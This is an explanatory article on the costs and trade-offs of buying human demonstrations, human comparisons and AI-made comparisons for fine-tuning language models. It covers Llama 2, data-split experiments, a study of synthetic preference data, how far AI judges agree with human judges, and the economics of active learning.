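A human comparison at $0.67 costs about 600 times as much as a judgment from GPT-4o, and over 2,000 times as much as the computing needed to train on the human comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that comparing a pair of Atari clips, which took a person a few seconds, cost 0.7 cents, so the $0.67 comparison is nearly 100 times as expensive.

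The price for a written example is a 2021 estimate and looks low for anything longer than a sentence or two. *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job listing from Mercor, which recruits people for AI training, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. At $55 an hour, an answer that takes ten minutes to write costs about $9.

Experts cost even more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120. Typical offers are lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job boards, gives a median of $90 an hour on 4 December 2026 for maths and science work open to US residents. At that rate, a comparison that takes five minutes costs $7.50,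 and a solution that takes half an hour to write costs $45.

Pay varies by platform as well as by field. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Workers may earn less than these rates, and developers may pay more because platforms charge fees. Prolific's fee made up a quarter of the cost of the hate-speech labels.

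### Llama 2's million comparisons

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 comparisons for every demonstration. They don't give prices, but at $0.67 each the comparisons would have cost about $950,000. The real figure was probably higher because the conversations averaged about four turns.

Many of the researchers originally preferred demonstrations, because a written answer gives a training signal for every word. During the project, they checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written, so they moved more of the effort to comparisons.

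Touvron and colleagues favour comparisons for two main reasons. Even good annotators vary a lot in how they write, and a model that copies them also learns from their worst answers. Copying also limits the model to what the best annotators can write, while comparisons don't. They considered reinforcement learning on comparisons highly effective for its cost and time.

That is the judgment of an experienced team, but they didn't test it by spending the same sum on each method. The number of comparisons is also partly due to Meta collecting a new batch every week to keep the reward model up to date. Quality mattered for demonstrations too. Results improved notably when the team set aside millions of examples from other sources and used a few thousand better ones.

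### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the choice with over 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarising forum posts, giving helpful replies, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems. They mainly used the base versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), which had learned only to continue text.

Each run had a budget of up to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples, and the rest were comparisons. The researchers used existing datasets for three tasks, and for maths they had GPT-4o write the solutions and judge the comparisons, so they didn't hire anyone to produce the examples. At first they treated every example as costing the same.

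With fewer than about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, the best results generally came from starting with some demonstrations and making most of the examples comparisons. On summaries, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations, so a poor split could waste three quarters of the budget. The pattern was similar when Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from responses individually marked good or bad, replaced DPO.

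But in maths, even the best split was only modestly better than spending everything on demonstrations. The 1,000-example threshold may not apply to a company that starts from a finished chat model, as the kettle shop probably would. Such a model has already learned from many demonstrations, so the company's first few hundred comparisons might be more useful than they were here.

### Why comparisons alone failed in maths

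Training a base model only on comparisons worked poorly. The smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually got better at summaries and instructions, but improved only modestly in maths.

One of the researchers' examples shows what went wrong. Two pairs of heels cost $33 and $66, and together they cost $5 less than a pair of boots, so the boots cost $104. The same base model answered this question after different kinds of training:

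| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | $94, with clear steps but the $5 subtracted instead of added |
| 10,000 comparisons | the same meaningless line of working repeated, with no answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | $104, with clear steps |

The researchers wanted numbered steps followed by a final number, but the base model often replied with a single word or phrase. DPO penalises large departures from the starting model, which makes this change of style difficult. Weakening the penalty helped slightly.

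The comparisons may also have contributed. A model already trained on 1,000 worked solutions wrote both answers in each pair, so most pairs probably contained two step-by-step solutions. Choosing between them shows which steps are better but does little to teach a model to write steps at all.

A few demonstrations fixed this. Using less than 10% of the budget for demonstrations improved results by 15% to 20% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The benefit was more gradual for following instructions, which requires a smaller change of style. The researchers read 50 answers from each model and found that the demonstrations had taught the model the format. The comparisons could then improve what it wrote within that format.

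### How the price ratio changes the answer

Counting every example equally favours demonstrations if they cost more than comparisons. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) writes a similar trade-off as a budget constraint:

ρ × n_answer + n_comparison ≤ B

Here B is the budget, a comparison costs 1 and a correct answer costs ρ, which is greater than 1. Buying a correct answer also provides a comparison, because anyone who knows the correct answer can tell which of two AI outputs is closer to it.

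The table below prices demonstrations and comparisons separately and shows what $1,000 would buy if a comparison cost $0.50.

| Price of a demonstration relative to a comparison | Price of a demonstration | All spent on demonstrations | Half spent on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| one fifth | $0.10 | 10,000 | 5,000 demonstrations, 1,000 comparisons |
| equal | $0.50 | 2,000 | 1,000 demonstrations, 1,000 comparisons |
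| twice | $1.00 | 1,000 | 500 demonstrations, 1,000 comparisons |
| ten times | $5.00 | 200 | 100 demonstrations, 1,000 comparisons |

Raghavendra and colleagues recalculated their maths and instruction results for these four ratios and for demonstrations at five times the price. At most of these price ratios, the best approach was still to buy some demonstrations first and then mostly comparisons. Spending heavily on demonstrations made sense only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

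At GPT-4o's prices, a demonstration costs about twice as much as a comparison. The human prices in the earlier papers imply a ratio between 0.75 and 1.5, but those prices come from different projects and years. A developer would get a better estimate by timing a few reviewers on both tasks.

How much longer a demonstration takes than a comparison depends heavily on how much people must read first. Suppose a reviewer reads a short refund request in 15 seconds, then needs four minutes to write a reply or 30 seconds to choose between two. Including reading time, the demonstration takes 5.7 times as long. If the case instead requires ten minutes of reading, then five minutes of writing or one minute of choosing, the demonstration takes only 1.4 times as long. In such cases, the written reply may be worth the extra four minutes.

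### Many splits come close to the best

A developer doesn't need to find the exact best split. Wang and colleagues looked for every split that came close, on the same four tasks and with three families of models. Most of their models had between 1 and 8 billion weights, and the largest had 14 billion. They call a split near-optimal if

performance ≥ (1 − ε) × best performance,

where ε is the loss the developer will accept. If the best split solves 80% of problems and ε is 10%, any split that solves at least 72% qualifies.

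With that tolerance, 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits qualified on most tasks. These figures are for budgets of at least 5,000 examples, because results with smaller budgets were erratic. The qualifying range tended to grow as the price of a demonstration rose, up to ten times that of a comparison. When the researchers made comparisons twice as expensive as demonstrations, to reflect the computing time DPO needs, the smallest Llama model had only one good split in maths.

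This and Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a poor split could waste three quarters of the data can both be true, because models improve slowly at large budgets. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% with 5,000 examples to 64% with 20,000. A split that gets only 60% from 20,000 examples is within 10% of the best, yet a better split might have reached the same accuracy with 5,000. When judgments are expensive, a 10% tolerance can therefore allow a lot of waste.

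Some ranges are also wide simply because training hardly changes the model, so the choice of split can't matter much. On helpfulness, for example, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights scored about 2.0 before training and only about 2.3 afterwards with a larger budget.

Good splits usually carried over from small models to larger ones. The researchers recommend trying five splits on the smallest model in a family, finding the range that comes within 5% or 10% of the best, and using the middle of that range for the larger model. This gave a near-optimal split in 94.3% of cases with the 5% tolerance and 97.1% with the 10% tolerance. Always splitting the budget evenly was much less reliable. For helpfulness with Llama models, it came within 5% of the best only 20% of the time, compared with 95% for splits found on the small model.

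The method saves computing but doesn't reduce the number of human judgments needed. To try all five splits with a budget of 10,000 examples, a developer needs 10,000 demonstrations for one extreme and 10,000 comparisons for the other. Someone who had bought all 20,000 would probably do better to train on all of them. By the researchers' figures, trying the splits costs about $2 in computing on a model with 1 billion weights and would cost about $10 on one with 8 billion. The saving of about $8 is tiny compared with the price of 10,000 extra human judgments.

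The method is more useful when the data already exist or an AI model can produce them cheaply. A developer could also try the splits on public data for a similar task, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a good split carries over from one dataset to another.

They repeated the experiment with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and good splits again carried over from small models to larger ones. The rewards came from automatic checks or an existing reward model, so this part of the study doesn't show how many human comparisons to buy for training a new reward model.

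### Human comparisons against AI-made ones

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, asked whether to buy human comparisons at all. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and an AI-made one at about 1 cent for chat replies and 2 cents for summaries. For chat replies, one human comparison costs as much as nearly 130 AI-made ones.

The researchers estimated the price of a human label by dividing the reported cost of a 2022 project by the number of examples it produced. In that project, crowd workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour from language models, which is different work from comparing two summaries. The human comparisons in the experiment came from existing datasets collected in other ways.

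For the AI-made data, a model with 8 billion weights generated the conversations and wrote two final answers for each. A second model, with 32 billion weights, judged each pair 32 times, and the majority verdict decided the winner. These judgments made up nearly 99% of the cost of the chat data.

The researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights, first on the preferred answers as demonstrations and then on the comparisons with DPO. They spent between $100 and $1,000 on each source, and also tried spending $13,000 on 10,000 human comparisons. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 new prompts.

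On chat replies, AI-made data brought most of the improvement within the first few hundred dollars. Adding more helped little and could make the replies worse. The win rate of Olmo 3, one of the three models, fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000, and more of its replies stopped mid-sentence.

The best human dataset, HelpSteer3, had hardly any effect at budgets up to $1,000, which bought at most 769 comparisons at $1.30 each. With 10,000 comparisons, which would cost $13,000, two of the three models did better than they ever had with AI-made data, but the third, Olmo 3, still did worse. Nearly as many AI-made comparisons cost only $100. Human comparisons can therefore be more useful individually, but they become competitive only at a much higher total cost.

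On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama 3.1 reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons and 72% with AI-made ones. A little human data even made Qwen2.5 worse:

| Human comparisons | Cost | Qwen2.5's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
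| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Qwen2.5 could already summarise before training, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset damaged this ability before there was enough data to improve on it. Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 had almost no such ability to lose. A developer who trained a model like Qwen2.5 on only a few hundred comparisons could wrongly conclude that human data doesn't work.

The conclusion for chat replies depends on the price of human comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per comparison, which made little difference. But at $0.10, the lowest price in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same 10,000 comparisons would cost $1,000 instead of $13,000, and at that budget human data would beat AI-made data on chat replies for two of the three models. If each comparison took five minutes at $55 an hour, all 10,000 would cost about $46,000.

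Splitting the money between human and AI comparisons didn't help. Spending 95% of $13,000 on people buys 9,500 human comparisons, but the remaining 5% buys about 64,000 AI comparisons for chat replies, so the AI comparisons still far outnumber the human ones. Even when 99% of the money went to people, the mixture was rarely better than the better source alone. With Llama 3.1, every mixture gave win rates of 52% to 56% on summaries, lower than either source alone. The researchers suggest that the weaker data diluted the stronger. They didn't test a small number of human comparisons on carefully chosen cases.

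### A human dataset that made models worse

The choice of human dataset mattered too. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) eventually made all three models worse at chat than they had been before that training. SHP counts one Reddit comment as preferred to another if it appeared later but got a higher score, without asking anyone which was more helpful.

Reddit users vote for jokes as well as helpful answers, and more visible comments get more votes. The comments also read like forum posts, so a model that copies them sounds less like an assistant. Banerjee and colleagues filtered SHP to four question-and-answer forums, took one pair per post and required a large difference in score. It still did much worse than HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines for comparing assistants' replies.

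Another dataset, from Anthropic, came from the same collection as the chat test prompts. It still did worse than HelpSteer3, so matching the test prompts wasn't enough to make a dataset the best choice.

More data doesn't make up for poor-quality preference data either. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set hardly improved the reward model. Performance rose steadily once the developers checked and filtered the data. They used fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs to guide the automatic selection of tens of millions more.

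### How far to trust the AI judge

An AI judge decided all the win rates in Banerjee and colleagues' main results. To check it, two of the researchers judged 50 of the same comparisons for each task. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Judges | Chat replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First researcher and AI judge | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
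| Second researcher and AI judge | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |

The AI judge agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. That isn't very reassuring for summaries, where the researchers' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.21. Their 60% agreement rate came from 50 cases, so it has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

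The judge's instructions may have helped the AI-made data on summaries, because they put conciseness ahead of covering more of the post. Models trained on AI-made summaries wrote 92 tokens on average, compared with 213 for models trained on human comparisons. Length is a less likely explanation for chat replies, where the instructions didn't mention it.

The win rate could also reflect a bias shared by the AI model that picked the winners in the AI-made training data and the one that judged the results. If both favor something that people don't, training on AI-made data would raise the win rate without making the answers better for people. Using a second AI judge can't rule this out, so people would need to compare the answers from models trained on each source.

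The experiment also compares whole datasets, which differ in more than who or what judged them. The human comparisons of summaries date from 2020, and the models learned to copy the preferred summaries as well as to rank them. A model from 2024 wrote the AI-made summaries. To measure the value of the human judgments themselves, researchers would need people and an AI model to judge the same pairs of answers.

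### When selecting cases saves money

Active learning reduces the number of judgments, but the selected cases may take longer to judge. Suppose it needs s times fewer judgments than random selection, and each selected case takes t times as long. Let k be the cost of selecting one case, as a fraction of the price of an ordinary judgment. If reviewers earn the same hourly rate for both kinds of case, the cost falls by a factor of

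s / (t + k).

Using an AI model in place of human reviewers, Lightman and colleagues estimated that selecting which cases to label cuts the number of step labels needed 2.6-fold. If selected cases take no longer to label than random ones, the labeling cost also falls 2.6-fold, not counting the cost of selection. If they take twice as long, it falls only 1.3-fold, and if they take 2.6 times as long, it doesn't fall at all.

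Selected cases may well take twice as long as random ones, because many selection rules favor difficult cases. When Xu and colleagues sent DeepSeek-R1 the most uncertain pairs, the total time averaged about 0.9 seconds per pair, compared with 0.4 for random pairs, although those totals may include the smaller model's time. The five-minute comparisons in *Skywork-Reward-V2* took 30 times as long as the quickest ones, so selected cases could be much slower.

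Slower labeling can more easily cancel out a smaller reduction in the number of labels. Luccioli and colleagues found that DistilBERT needed 10% to 20% fewer labels with active learning, which makes s between 1.11 and 1.25. If a reviewer took 25% longer to label each selected comment, there would be no saving.

Selection also costs money. Suppose an ordinary comparison costs $0.67, and active learning needs 1,000 judgments instead of 2,600, but each takes twice as long and so costs twice as much. The random set costs $1,742 and the selected set $1,340, which leaves $402 to pay for generating and scoring the candidates. That is about 40 cents per selected case, and the total would cover a lot of computing but very little of an engineer's time.

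If setting up the system costs $5,000, the developer needs about 12,400 selected comparisons at these prices to recover that cost. With expert judgments at $45 each and the same other assumptions, the developer needs only 185. Active learning therefore makes the most financial sense when each judgment is expensive, provided that it reduces the number needed.

A developer should also compare active learning with having an AI model label everything. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 530 human labels chosen by active learning cost $44. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, plus about $6 for a smaller model to filter them first. As with expert and crowd labels in ad review, paying more for fewer labels makes sense only if the model trained on them is better.
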